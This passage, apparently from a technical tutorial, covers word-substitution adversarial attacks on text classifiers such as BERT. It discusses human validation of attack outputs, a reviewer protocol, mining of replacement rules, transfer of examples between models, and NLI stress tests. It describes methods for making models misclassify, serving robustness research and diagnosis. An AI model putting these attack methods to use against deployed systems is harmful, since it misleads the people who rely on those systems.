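| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm attack | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

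People disagreed with the dataset's label on 28% of the edited texts and 11% of the unedited ones, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. On BAE's texts, people's labels matched the dataset's barely more often than chance. But participants suspected these texts less often than those from most other attacks, probably because BERT's suggestions are fluent. A reviewer who checks only whether a text reads well would accept many of BAE's invalid examples.

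Changing a larger share of the words had no measurable effect on whether people gave the text its original label, though it did make the text look less natural. Limiting the share of words that can be changed may therefore do little to keep the examples valid.

Hauser and colleagues came to a much more negative conclusion by having workers rate single replacements. For each of four attacks, workers saw 100 replacements, each highlighted in a short stretch of the surrounding text, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the change preserved the meaning. The share that scored above 5 ("Somewhat Agree") was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

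The group then estimated how many whole examples were valid, counting an example only if every replacement in it was acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of examples with i replacements, then

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) × qⁱ.

With q = 0.24, an example with one replaced word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 6% with two replacements and 1% with three. Most attacks change several words, so the share of successful attacks that are valid is only about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. The claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid comes from this calculation.

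The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate of the share of valid examples too high, partly because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But if good replacements tend to occur together, the estimate is too low. In the extreme case where 24% of texts had only good replacements and the rest had only bad ones, 24% of the examples would be valid.

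The strict standard matters more. Under it, a review with nine replacements fails if one is doubtful, even if everyone can still see that the review is negative. So TextFooler's examples can be about 4% valid in one study and keep their original label 86% of the time in another. The 4% figure is not the share of flips that are real classification errors.

Chiang and Lee found that most PWWS replacements were synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word. PWWS made about six replacements per news text, so this finding supports the stricter study's conclusion about meaning. They did not ask people to label the texts, so their count doesn't show how many texts had changed topic.

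### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks can also change a text's meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes a beam search that deletes words or replaces them with a masked language model's suggestions. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on several tasks. Human reviewers in a 2024 competition examined a sample of its outputs, almost all of them fact-checking texts that had fooled a classifier based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They found that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. On that same task and classifier, the attack averaged 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of preserved meaning.

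Fazla and colleagues suspect that the language model's suggestions caused most of the changes in meaning and that deletions caused much of the nonsense. A change in meaning is especially serious in fact-checking because the altered claim may deserve a different verdict.

Two other studies had more favourable results. In *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers compared 100 altered instructions for language models with the originals and found at least 85% acceptable. The researchers had tuned each attack's settings to preserve meaning. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people with experience of academic writing looked for the altered paragraph in a research paper and found synonym replacements hard to spot. This is evidence only that the replacements read naturally, and one odd word is easier to overlook in a paper than in a single sentence.

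Researchers now also use language models as judges. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label texts from five label-only attacks on BERT. On short film reviews, it gave the original label to 91.5% of unedited texts but 61% to 66% of edited ones. For each attack, on both short and long reviews, GPT-4o's figure was within about four percentage points of that of Guo's ten volunteers. The comparison is rough because the examples GPT-4o labeled and those the volunteers labeled came from searches with different query budgets.

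GPT-4o was also asked whether it fully understood each text. For news items altered by LBA, it gave the original topic 87% of the time but said it fully understood only 16% of them. As before, changes that preserve a text's label can still remove much of its meaning.

Similar averages don't show that a model and a person agree on individual texts. The main danger is that a model judge may share the fault the tester is looking for. If an edit fools both the judge and the model under test, the judge will reject a real error as invalid. This is a realistic worry, since LBA also flipped most of a GPT-4o model's correct answers on short film reviews. A model judge is useful for sorting a large batch of examples, but people should label a random sample of the accepted and rejected texts.

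### What strict thresholds discard

TFAdjusted's low success rates don't mean that nearly all of TextFooler's flips were invalid. Hauser and colleagues object that the thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 mark where people agree on average, and so exclude many replacements that people accepted. In one of Morris's own examples, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT's label changed from negative to positive with 87% confidence. This looks like a real error, because the words are close in meaning and the sentence still advises some readers to stay away. TFAdjusted found no adversarial example for that text.

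Berger and colleagues found that a word-similarity threshold of 0.9 also leaves an attack very few texts to try. TFAdjusted may therefore fail for that reason, rather than because BERT handles synonyms well.

Looser thresholds give very different results. With a word similarity of 0.7 and a sentence similarity of 0.85, the corrected version of TextFooler from Hauser et al. flipped 23% of BERT's correct answers on news texts and 43% on Yelp reviews. At 0.8 and 0.90, the rates were 8% and 11%. Hauser et al. used a different sentence encoder from Morris et al., so their sentence similarity scores are not directly comparable. They did not have people rate the examples from these settings, so the title "BERT is Robust!" claims more than the evidence supports.

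For diagnosis, it makes sense to use moderate thresholds and have people reject the bad examples. Strict thresholds save reviewers' time, but they also remove valid examples, which the tester then never sees.

### A review protocol

The studies above suggest the following procedure.

1. Undo the edits that each flip doesn't need, so that reviewers have fewer changes to judge.
2. Mix the edited texts with a similar number of unedited ones. No reviewer should see two versions of the same text.
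3. Ask at least three people, and preferably five, to label each text. Don't tell them which texts are edited, what the original label was, or what the model answered. Allow "unclear" as an answer.
4. Ask whether each text looks natural, still without showing the original.
5. Only then show each pair side by side with the changes highlighted, and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning.
6. Accept an example if a majority chosen in advance, such as four out of five, gives it the original label. Keep disputed texts in a separate group.

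The unedited texts serve as a baseline. They should include the original of each edited text, shown to different reviewers, because some dataset labels are wrong. In one of Morris's examples, a critic complained that missteps sent a good story "down the path of the mundane". BERT labelled this positive with 99% confidence, and TextFooler's edits changed BERT's label to negative. The attack counted as a success, although most readers would call both versions negative.

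It is also better to ask people whether the changes preserve the meaning than whether the two texts are "similar". Morris's group warn that people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. In a trial by Hauser's group, many workers accepted "bad" as a replacement for "good". The group then explained the task more clearly and added test pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", to screen out careless workers.

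Reviewers will still disagree. When ten judges chose among Morris's five options, the most popular option got only about five votes on average. A tester should therefore report both how many examples the reviewers accepted and how often they agreed.

### Correcting the success rate

Suppose a tester attacks 200 inputs that the model first answered correctly, and the search flips 170 of them, a success rate of 85%. Reviewers find that 40% of the 170 examples are valid. That leaves 0.40 × 170 = 68 confirmed errors, and a confirmed success rate of

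68/200 = 0.85 × 0.40 = 34%.

If the reviewers are right, at least 34% of these inputs have a valid adversarial example in the search space. The search stopped at the first flip for each input, so it may have missed valid examples for the 102 inputs whose examples were rejected. It may also have missed valid examples for the 30 inputs where it found no flip.

The correction can reveal a difference between attacks with the same uncorrected success rate. In Guo's tests on short film reviews, LBA and the older attack HLA both flipped 93.6% of BERT's correct answers with 100 queries per review. Volunteers gave the original label to 70.4% of LBA's examples and 62.8% of HLA's. Multiplying the success rate by these shares gives corrected rates of about 66% and 59%. These are estimates, because the volunteers labelled only 50 examples from each attack.

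A small sample makes the corrected rate uncertain. If reviewers check a random 50 of the 170 examples and accept 20, the estimate is still 34%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 44%. Checking all 170 removes this uncertainty and gives the tester more confirmed errors to study.

The tester can also use the rejected examples to improve the search. If 30 of the 102 contain an antonym, the tester can ban antonyms and search those inputs again. If the new search finds valid examples for 20 more inputs, the lower bound rises to 88/200, or 44%.

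## Turning single errors into a described failure mode

Once reviewers have confirmed an error, the tester knows that the model mishandles one text. For example, a classifier labelled the invented review "A slow plot with a feeble ending" positive. The classifier may treat "slow" as favourable, or it may fail to treat "feeble" as criticism. Or its score for this review may have been so close to the threshold that almost any two changes would have flipped the label. The single flip is consistent with all three explanations, although they make different predictions about other reviews.

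A tester can choose between possible causes of an error only by stating a general claim and trying it on more inputs. The claim is usually a replacement rule, an edit such as "movie" to "film" that applies to many texts. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) classifies adversarial examples as "local" explanations, which concern one input, and rules as "global" explanations, which concern the whole model.

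### Testing a suspected failure

Getting from confirmed errors to a failure mode takes five steps:

1. Undo the edits that the flips don't need, and group errors that may share a cause.
2. State a candidate rule exactly enough for a program to apply it, including the context and the wrong answer that should result.
3. Apply the rule to inputs that the search never used, and have people check that the correct answers stay the same.
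4. Make a control edit of the same size to the same inputs.
5. Report how many inputs the rule applied to and how many answers each edit flipped.

For a classifier, the tester can group errors by the words that changed and the wrong label that resulted. Free-form answers are harder to group, because automatic methods tend to sort them by subject. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model describe how each wrong answer differs from the correct one, then clusters the questions and descriptions together. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to label the first major mistake in each answer and merge the labels into broader categories. Some errors won't fit any group. On five models, *ProbeLLM*'s clustering program left between 32% and 51% of the errors ungrouped.

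New inputs matter because a search compares many rules and keeps the ones that look best. Suppose that 500 candidate rules each apply to 200 inputs and each has a true flip rate of 1%. A typical rule will flip two answers, but the highest count among the 500 will probably be seven or more, an apparent rate of at least 3.5%. On new inputs, that rule's rate will fall back to about 1%.

The control edit shows whether the rule does more damage than any other small change would. Without it, an analyst can easily pick the wrong cause. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) warns that people sometimes blame a feature that is just as common in the texts the model gets right. Wu and colleagues (2019) argue that analysts should test their hypotheses explicitly, and their error analysis tool, *Errudite*, rewrites inputs automatically for this purpose.

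In an invented example, a sentiment classifier correctly labels 2,000 new reviews, of which 400 are negative and contain "movie". The tester replaces "movie" with "film" in those 400. As a control, the tester replaces a different neutral noun with a close synonym in the original versions of the same reviews.

| | "Movie" to "film" | Control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews edited | 400 | 400 |
| Answers flipped | 40 | 12 |
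| Flip rate where the edit applies | 10% | 3% |
| Flipped by this edit only | 33 | 5 |

Seven reviews flip under both edits, so they are probably just fragile. The other 38 flip under only one edit, and they split 33 to 5. If both edits were equally likely to cause an error, a split at least this uneven would happen about four times in a million. This is good evidence that the choice between "movie" and "film" affects this classifier's predictions.

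### How a program can find rules

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) automated much of this work in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*. Their method needs only the model's predicted labels. It generates paraphrases that flip the model's answer, turns them into candidate rules, discards the rules that often change the meaning, and selects a short list for a person to check.

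The program generates paraphrases by back-translation through Portuguese and French. The translation models also give a probability P(x′ | x) for each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x. These probabilities aren't comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases has to divide the probability among them. The method therefore divides by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

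S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x)).

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with the texts "good" and "good movie". The paraphrase "great" has a probability of 0.2, and "great movie" has a probability of 0.1. Dividing each by the probability that the original text comes back unchanged, which is 0.7 for "good" and 0.35 for "good movie", gives both paraphrases a score of 0.29.

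The program sends the paraphrases to the model under test until one changes the answer or the scores fall below a threshold. Crowdworkers judged a sample of paraphrases, and a threshold of 0.0008 best separated the good ones from the bad. That is very loose, since a paraphrase can be 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence and still pass.

Next, the program turns each successful paraphrase into several candidate rules. Suppose the answer changes when "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?" The smallest edit that accounts for the difference replaces "What" with "Which". The program also generates versions that include neighbouring words, such as "What color" to "Which color", and versions that replace words with their parts of speech, such as "What NOUN" to "Which NOUN". A narrow rule is more likely to preserve the meaning but applies to fewer texts.

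The filter keeps a rule only if at least 90% of the texts the rule produces pass the similarity threshold. The rule that changes "What" to "Which" fails because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?", but the version that requires a noun after "What" passes.

Thousands of rules could survive, many of them nearly identical, and a person will look at only a few. The program therefore looks for a set R, no larger than a chosen limit, that maximises

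Σₓ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) × F(x, r),

where r(x) is the text that rule r produces from x, and F is 1 if r(x) is an acceptable paraphrase that flips the answer and 0 if it isn't. The maximum means that each input counts only once, through the rule that works best on it. If rule A flips inputs 1 to 6, rule B flips inputs 1 to 5 and rule C flips inputs 7 to 9, the best pair is A and C. B flips more answers than C, but A already covers all of them.

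Finding the best set exactly is impractical, so the program repeatedly adds the rule that increases the total most. This greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

### What the rules revealed

Ribeiro and colleagues tested a model that answered questions about a paragraph, one that answered questions about an image, and one that labelled film reviews. The flip rates below are shares of all the validation inputs that each model originally answered correctly.

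| Task | Rule | Example of a changed answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | "What is" to "What's" | "What's the NASUWT?": from "Trade unions" to "Teachers in Wales" | 2% |
| Paragraph | "?" to "??" | "How long is the Rhine??": from "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000" | 3% |
| Image | "What NOUN" to "Which NOUN" | "Which color is the jet?": from "Gray" to "White" | 3.9% |
| Image | "color" to "colour" | "What colour is the tray?": from "Pink" to "Green" | 2.2% |
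| Reviews | "movie" to "film" | "Yeah, the film pretty much sucked": from negative to positive | 2% |
| Reviews | "film" to "movie" | "Excellent movie": from positive to negative | 1% |
| Reviews | "is" to "was" | "Ray Charles was legendary": from positive to negative | 4% |

The models are old, but the rules are good examples of useful diagnoses. A developer can quickly understand each rule, find the inputs it affects, and check whether a later model still has the problem.

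A low flip rate can hide a severe failure. Nie (2019), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a blog post about the paper, points out that perhaps only 2.2% of the image questions contain "color". If so, changing the spelling would flip the answer to every question that contains the word. The overall flip rate is the share of inputs the rule applies to multiplied by the flip rate among those inputs, which is 20% × 10% = 2% in the invented example above. A tester should report both factors, since the first measures how common the condition is and the second measures how badly the model handles it.

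The published rates also have no controls. Most of the rules flip between 1% and 4% of answers, but another harmless edit might flip just as many. If it did, the failure would be better described as general instability than as trouble with contractions or with "film".

Counting only inputs that the model first answered correctly also leaves out the mistakes that an unstable model corrects when the wording changes. The image model got 44% of its validation questions wrong, so it had many mistakes to correct. Comparing overall accuracy before and after the edit would show a rule's net effect.

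### The user studies

The first of two experiments compared single adversarial examples. For each of 100 image questions and 100 film reviews, three crowdworkers had ten attempts to find a paraphrase that changed the model's answer. Other workers then judged whether the resulting paraphrases kept the original meaning.

| | Image questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Workers writing their own paraphrases | 34% | 25% |
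| Program's highest-scoring paraphrase | 36% | 26% |
| Workers choosing from the program's best five | 45% | 33% |

The program did about as well as the workers, and the combination did best because people could discard the program's mistakes. In about a third of the comparisons between workers and the program, only one of them succeeded. The program made small edits, such as changing "men" to "males", while workers restructured sentences or added details they could see, as when one changed "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?".

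In the second experiment, 26 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or language processing wrote their own rules. They could immediately see how many errors each rule caused, and they chose up to ten rules for each task. They then reviewed 20 of the program's rules and accepted those that preserved meaning. At most ten of the accepted rules counted.

| | Image questions | Film reviews |
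|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by the experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Answers flipped by the program's accepted rules | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Answers flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent reviewing the program's rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

Ribeiro and colleagues describe this as three to four times as many mistakes, though the figures in the table give ratios of 4.7 for images and 3.3 for reviews. The program's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Ribeiro's group chose and scored the rules on the same validation data. The experts did this too, but the program compared far more rules, so its selected rules were more likely to have scored well by chance.

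The experts accepted an average of 17.3 of the 20 rules for reviews but only 8.7 of the 20 for images, even though every rule had passed the 90% filter. One rejected rule changed "are" to "is", producing "Where is the water bottles". Another deleted "on" after a verb, which turned "What is on the background?" into "What is the background?". So people need to check rules as well as single examples, and a bad rule does more harm than a bad example because it produces many invalid texts at once. For example, *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020) lists replacing "first" with "second" among an attack's successful rules, even though this changes the meaning and the attack is supposed to preserve it.

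### Which errors carry over to other models

A rule that works on one classifier may describe a quirk of that classifier or a problem that many models share. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) investigated this with 63 models. Sixty were LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs and convolutional networks (CNNs) of various sizes, which read text as words, characters, or both. The other three were BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT.

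For each model, the group attacked 1,000 texts with PWWS and with Alzantot's genetic algorithm, using WordNet synonyms. They then tried 500 of the successful examples on the other models. The table shows the average share of PWWS examples from news texts that the second model also misclassified.

| Found on | Tried on LSTMs | Tried on CNNs | Tried on the BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
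| CNNs | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Even within a family, most examples that fooled one model didn't fool another. A flipped answer is therefore more likely to depend on details of the particular model than on a weakness that all similar models share. Between families, examples found on BERT-family models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time, but the rate in the other direction was only 19.0%.

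Some models are easier to fool than others, whatever the source of the examples. To allow for this, Yuan and colleagues trained each model twice with different random starting parameters and measured how often examples found on one copy fooled the other. They used this transfer rate as the base rate. They then changed one feature of the source model at a time and measured how far the transfer rate fell below the base rate.

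| Feature that differed | Fall with PWWS | Fall with the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | 28.6 points | 3.0 points |
| Architecture | 19.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Word vectors | 8.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Number of layers | 6.6 points | 1.3 points |

The tokenizer divides a text into the units the model reads, such as words or characters. It ranks first with both attacks, but with the genetic algorithm the differences are too small to matter much. The comparison is also flawed because the models that read both words and characters started from ELMo, a set of representations pretrained on a large amount of text, and the character models did not. Some of the effect that Yuan's group attribute to the tokenizer may come from this extra training.

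### Mining rules from a group of models

If few single examples transfer, rules that work on several different models at once might do better. Yuan and colleagues combined a small number of models into an ensemble by averaging their raw scores for each label. They chose the members with a genetic algorithm that maximised

f(S) = (1/|T|) Σₜ maxₛ minₐ r(s, t, a),

where S is the ensemble, T is the whole pool, and r(s, t, a) is the share of examples found on model s with attack a that also fool model t. For each model t in the pool, the formula judges every other member of the ensemble by the less transferable of its two attacks and keeps the best member's rate. An ensemble therefore scores well if every model in the pool resembles at least one of its members. Ensembles of more than six models brought little improvement.

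To find rules, a program went through the training texts and tried every allowed substitute ŵ for every word w. It gave each rule a score for each correct label y:

h(y, w → ŵ) = average of [g(x; y) − g(x̂; y)] + Σ over z ≠ y of [g(x̂; z) − g(x; z)],

where g is the ensemble's raw score for a label, x is the original text, x̂ is the text after the replacement, and z runs over the wrong labels. The rule's score is high if the replacement usually lowers the correct label's score and raises the others.

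To attack a new text, the program applies the highest-scoring rules that fit, changing at most 30% of the words. It never queries the model under test. The table compares these rules with two ordinary searches and a set of rules based only on word counts in the training data.

| Source of the edits | Queries per news text | News, all 63 models | News, BERT | Film reviews, all 63 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
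| Rules from the ensemble | 0 | 69.0% | 33.0% | 87.7% |
| Rules from word counts | 0 | 39.6% | 19.7% | 79.0% |
| PWWS | 176 | 69.1% | 33.2% | 92.0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 381 | 82.4% | 65.5% | 95.8% |

On news texts, the mined rules matched PWWS without querying the model under test. But the 63 models include the six in the ensemble, and all of them learned from the same data. A fairer test used natural language inference and three models that were not used to mine the rules. The rules flipped 68% to 74% of the answers, about as many as TextFooler did with 24 queries per text.

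These results show that the models share weaknesses, but the edited texts are poor diagnostic examples. Without queries, the attack can't stop as soon as the answer flips, so it may change many more words than necessary. The group also reports no human check of the results. One example that fooled all 63 models changed "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush", and another had lawmakers deciding "to contract the space agency's budget". To use the rules for diagnosis, a tester would have to apply them one at a time and have people check them.

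### Linking a rule to the training data

Yuan and colleagues suspected that the rules worked because of accidental associations between words and labels in the training data. They measured these with pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Its usual definition is

PMI(w, z) = log₂ [p(w, z) / (p(w) p(z))],

where p(w, z) is the probability that a word and a label occur together. PMI is zero if the word is equally common with and without the label, positive if the two occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often.

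Suppose that half of the training reviews are positive, that 60% of the reviews containing "film" are positive, and that 40% of those containing "movie" are. Then PMI is log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.26 for "film" with "positive" and log₂(0.4/0.5) = −0.32 for "film" with "negative". For "movie", the two values are the other way round. Yuan's group turn such values into a rule score by using PMI in place of the ensemble's raw scores in the formula for h. For "movie" to "film" in negative reviews, this gives

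[0.26 − (−0.32)] + [0.26 − (−0.32)] ≈ 1.17.

A model that learned these associations would see the edited review as more positive, although the two words mean the same thing.

Several of the mined rules fit this account. In the film-review data, "toilet" was associated only with negative reviews and "bathroom" only with positive ones. "Bizarre" was equally associated with both labels, while "outlandish" was associated only with positive reviews. Yuan and colleagues conclude from these differences that the training data is biased.

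The differences show that the associations exist, but not that they caused the flips. Rare words often have extreme PMI values by chance. A word that occurs once, in a positive review, gets the highest possible value for that label. The group also lists only ten successful rules. If rules that fail to flip answers have PMI differences just as large, PMI explains very little.

The rules based only on word counts provide a better test. If simple associations between words and labels explained everything, these rules should work as well as the ensemble's. They came close on film reviews (79.0% against 87.7%) but fell well short on news (39.6% against 69.0%).

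Associations may explain less than 39.6% of the news attacks, because the attack changes up to 30% of the words and random synonyms would flip some answers too. Yuan's group didn't measure how many. The remaining gap of 29 points doesn't measure the models' own contribution either. The ensemble learned from the same data, so its scores also reflect patterns that single-word counts miss, such as phrases and combinations of words.

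### Separating the possible causes

The table lists evidence that would support each of four causes.

| Suspected cause | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| Word associated with a label in the training data | Flips mostly go towards that label. Different kinds of model trained on the same data share the failure, and balancing the word's labels before retraining removes it. |
| Word or phrasing missing from the training data | Other missing phrasings fail too, often in several directions. Adding correctly labelled examples removes the failure. |
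| Tokenizer | Other words that the tokenizer splits in the same way also fail. Changing only the tokenizer removes the failure. |
| Architecture or training run | Another architecture, or another copy with a different random start, doesn't have the failure after training on the same data. |

The direction of the flips is the easiest evidence to collect, because it requires only queries. In the examples that Ribeiro and colleagues print, changing "movie" to "film" flips predictions from negative to positive, and changing "film" to "movie" flips them from positive to negative, as an association between "film" and praise would produce. But changing "this" to "that" flips one example each way, which is hard to explain by a simple association with one label. They print only two examples for each rule, however, and a proper test would count all the flips in each direction.

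The image model's errors on "Which" questions probably have a different cause. Its training questions all began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How". Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest that "colour" causes errors because the data came mostly from Americans. Neither explanation is certain, and the rule that changes "What" to "Which" also flipped 1% of the answers from the paragraph model, which had different training data.

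Changing the data or the tokenizer and retraining gives the strongest evidence about the cause, but a tester with only black-box access can't do this to the model under test. The tester can retrain a similar open model, which shows that a cause is possible but not that it operates in the original. Trying the rule on other existing models takes less work but gives weaker evidence, since they usually differ in several ways at once. In many cases, the tester should report the failure mode as established and its cause as a hypothesis.

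### Writing the description

A good description also says where the failure stops. Huang and colleagues give a language model a few typical errors from each group, along with some atypical ones, each paired with the most similar question that the model under test got right. The pairs help prevent overly broad descriptions, such as "fails at physics" for a model that fails only at one kind of calculation.

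Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a group of inputs is worth describing:

- coverage = errors in the group / all errors
- error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

If a model makes 200 errors on a test, and a group contains 20 of them along with 40 correct answers, the group's coverage is 10% and its error ratio is 0.5. A vague description such as "complex problem solving" can have high coverage but too low an error ratio to be useful as a warning.

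Programs are only moderately good at writing these descriptions. Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could rediscover groups they already knew to be error-prone, and rated the matches from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). Showing GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the data. A method from an earlier study, which clustered the questions first, never scored above 3.3.

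Readers can also misapply a description. In the same study, 20 people predicted whether a language model would fail on particular questions, before and after reading descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen improved overall, but accuracy on questions about moral scenarios fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because readers matched the questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply.

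A usable description for the invented classifier might be "Replacing 'movie' with 'film' in negative reviews makes the classifier output 'positive' 10% of the time, compared with 3% for a similar change to another noun." If further tests showed that the label never flips in reviews containing a strong word such as "terrible", the tester should add that.

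## How the method differs from stress tests and other evaluations

In the invented "movie" and "film" example, the tester started with errors that a search had found and worked towards a general description. In a stress test, the tester instead chooses a phenomenon first, such as negation, then builds a fixed set of items that contain it and gives every model the same items.

### Stress tests for language inference

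In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) chose which phenomena to test by studying the mistakes of one model, then among the most accurate on MNLI. They read 100 of its wrong answers from each of two development sets and sorted them by likely cause. In the set with the same genres as the training data, they attributed 29% of the errors to word overlap. The model tended to answer "entailment" when the two sentences shared many words and "neutral" when they shared few. Another 13% of the errors involved negation, 12% involved real-world knowledge and 5% involved antonyms. They found no clear cause for 26%.

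They then wrote programs to generate items for six phenomena:

- Antonyms: replace a word in a sentence with its opposite from WordNet and pair the new sentence with the original, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". The correct label is contradiction.
- Numbers: take a sentence from an algebra problem and change a quantity. "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" entails "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement".
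- Word overlap: add "and true is true" to the hypothesis.
- Negation: add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis.
- Length: add "and true is true" to the premise five times.
- Spelling: swap two neighbouring letters in a random word of the hypothesis, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.

The added phrases are tautologies, statements that are always true. Adding one to the premise or the hypothesis doesn't change the situations in which that sentence is true, so it can't change the relation between premise and hypothesis.

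The table shows accuracy for the model whose errors the group had studied, an ensemble that did almost as well on ordinary pairs, and a simple baseline that only combines word vectors. Random guessing would give 33%.

| Test | Model studied | Ensemble | Word-vector baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 74.2% | 73.7% | 63.5% |
| Antonyms | 15.1% | 11.6% | 6.3% |
| Numbers | 21.2% | 30.3% | 30.3% |
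| Word overlap | 47.2% | 58.3% | 53.6% |
| Negation | 39.5% | 52.4% | 43.7% |
| Length | 48.2% | 63.7% | 48.0% |
| Spelling | 51.1% | 68.3% | 60.3% |

The model with the best score on ordinary pairs had the lowest score of the six models on numbers, word overlap, negation and spelling. It may have relied more on superficial patterns than the others. But the tests cover phenomena taken from this model's own errors, which puts it at a disadvantage.

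The name of a stress test can be misleading about why a model fails, as the negation results show. The extra errors in that test were mostly false "neutral" answers. False "contradiction" answers did not become more common, although Naik's group had expected the word "not" to encourage them because crowdworkers often use it when they write contradictions. The word-overlap test works as a control here, since it adds a similar phrase without "not" to the same pairs. That phrase alone cut the studied model's accuracy by 27.0 percentage points, and the negated phrase cut it by only 7.7 points more. Most of the drop apparently came from adding irrelevant words, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to negation.

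### Why added distractors did not suit this task

Naik and colleagues took the idea of adversarial evaluation from Jia and Liang, whose distracting sentences had fooled so many reading-comprehension systems. Those sentences came from a four-step procedure. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the program did the following:

1. It changed some of the question's words, using antonyms and nearby word vectors, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign".
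2. It picked a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that contradicted the correct answer.

Naik's group gave three reasons for not using this method on sentence pairs, one of which is that it can change the correct label. Suppose a tester adds "A swimmer wants to head for the pool" to the hypothesis about the runner. The premise doesn't mention a swimmer, so "entailment" is no longer correct. Adding the sentence to the premise is safer, but it could still change the label of a neutral pair by settling something the original premise left open.

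They also objected that a drop in score is hard to interpret. Jia and Liang did sort 100 of one system's failures by how the distractor differed from the question. A name had changed in 75 of them, a word had been replaced by its antonym in 33, and a number or date had changed in 17, with some overlap. But these counts do not show that the system is worse with names than with numbers, because they leave out how often it answered correctly despite each kind of distractor.

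The remaining reason was that premises and hypotheses are usually single sentences. This objection is weaker, because repeating "and true is true" five times doesn't make a normal sentence either. The tautologies are suitable because they add no information about the subject of the pair.

### Choosing the phenomenon or choosing the input

A stress test measures how often any given model fails on a chosen phenomenon, while an attack starts from a given input and searches for any allowed edit that makes one particular model fail. The two methods can give very different failure rates even with the same edits. Suppose that each allowed edit has a 2% chance of flipping a model's answer, independently of the others. A test that makes one edit to each input will give a failure rate of 2%, but an attack that can try 50 edits per input will succeed on 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, of the inputs.

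Jia and Liang ran both kinds of evaluation on the same questions. AddOneSent used a single random distractor, the same for every system, so it was in effect a stress test. AddSent tried up to five distractors on each system and used the one that lowered its score most. A third method, AddAny, searches for any ten words that lower the score, grammatical or not. The table shows F1 scores for one system, the BiDAF ensemble.

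| Added text | BiDAF ensemble's F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0 |
| Random distractor (AddOneSent) | 46.9 |
| Worst distractor for this system (AddSent) | 34.2 |
| Worst distractor for another system, Match-LSTM | 39.1 |
| Words found by searching this system (AddAny) | 2.7 |
| Words found by searching Match-LSTM | 60.9 |

AddAny, the freer search, lowered the score of the system it queried far more than AddOneSent did, but the examples it found transferred poorly to the other system. BiDAF's AddAny score of 2.7 therefore reflects its performance against a search tailored to it, while the AddOneSent score also gives some evidence about the effect of distracting sentences in general.

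Looking for the worst case makes people seem less reliable too. Crowdworkers scored 92.6 on the original questions and 89.2 with one random distractor sentence added, but only 79.5 when scored on their worst result from up to five versions. Most of their mistakes had nothing to do with the added sentence. People occasionally slip, and more attempts give them more chances to do so. When the systems failed, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

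A tester who wants to compare models should give them identical items, because attack success rates for two models come from different texts and the search may suit one model better than the other. Replacement rules combine searching with testing on identical items, because a search finds the rule and the tester then applies it to inputs that weren't used in the search.

### Errors that label-preserving attacks miss

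The antonym test can expose a fault that an ordinary attack can't. Here c(x) is the correct label of a text x, f(x) is the model's answer, and x′ is the edited text. In both cases, the model answers correctly before the edit.

| | Correct label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
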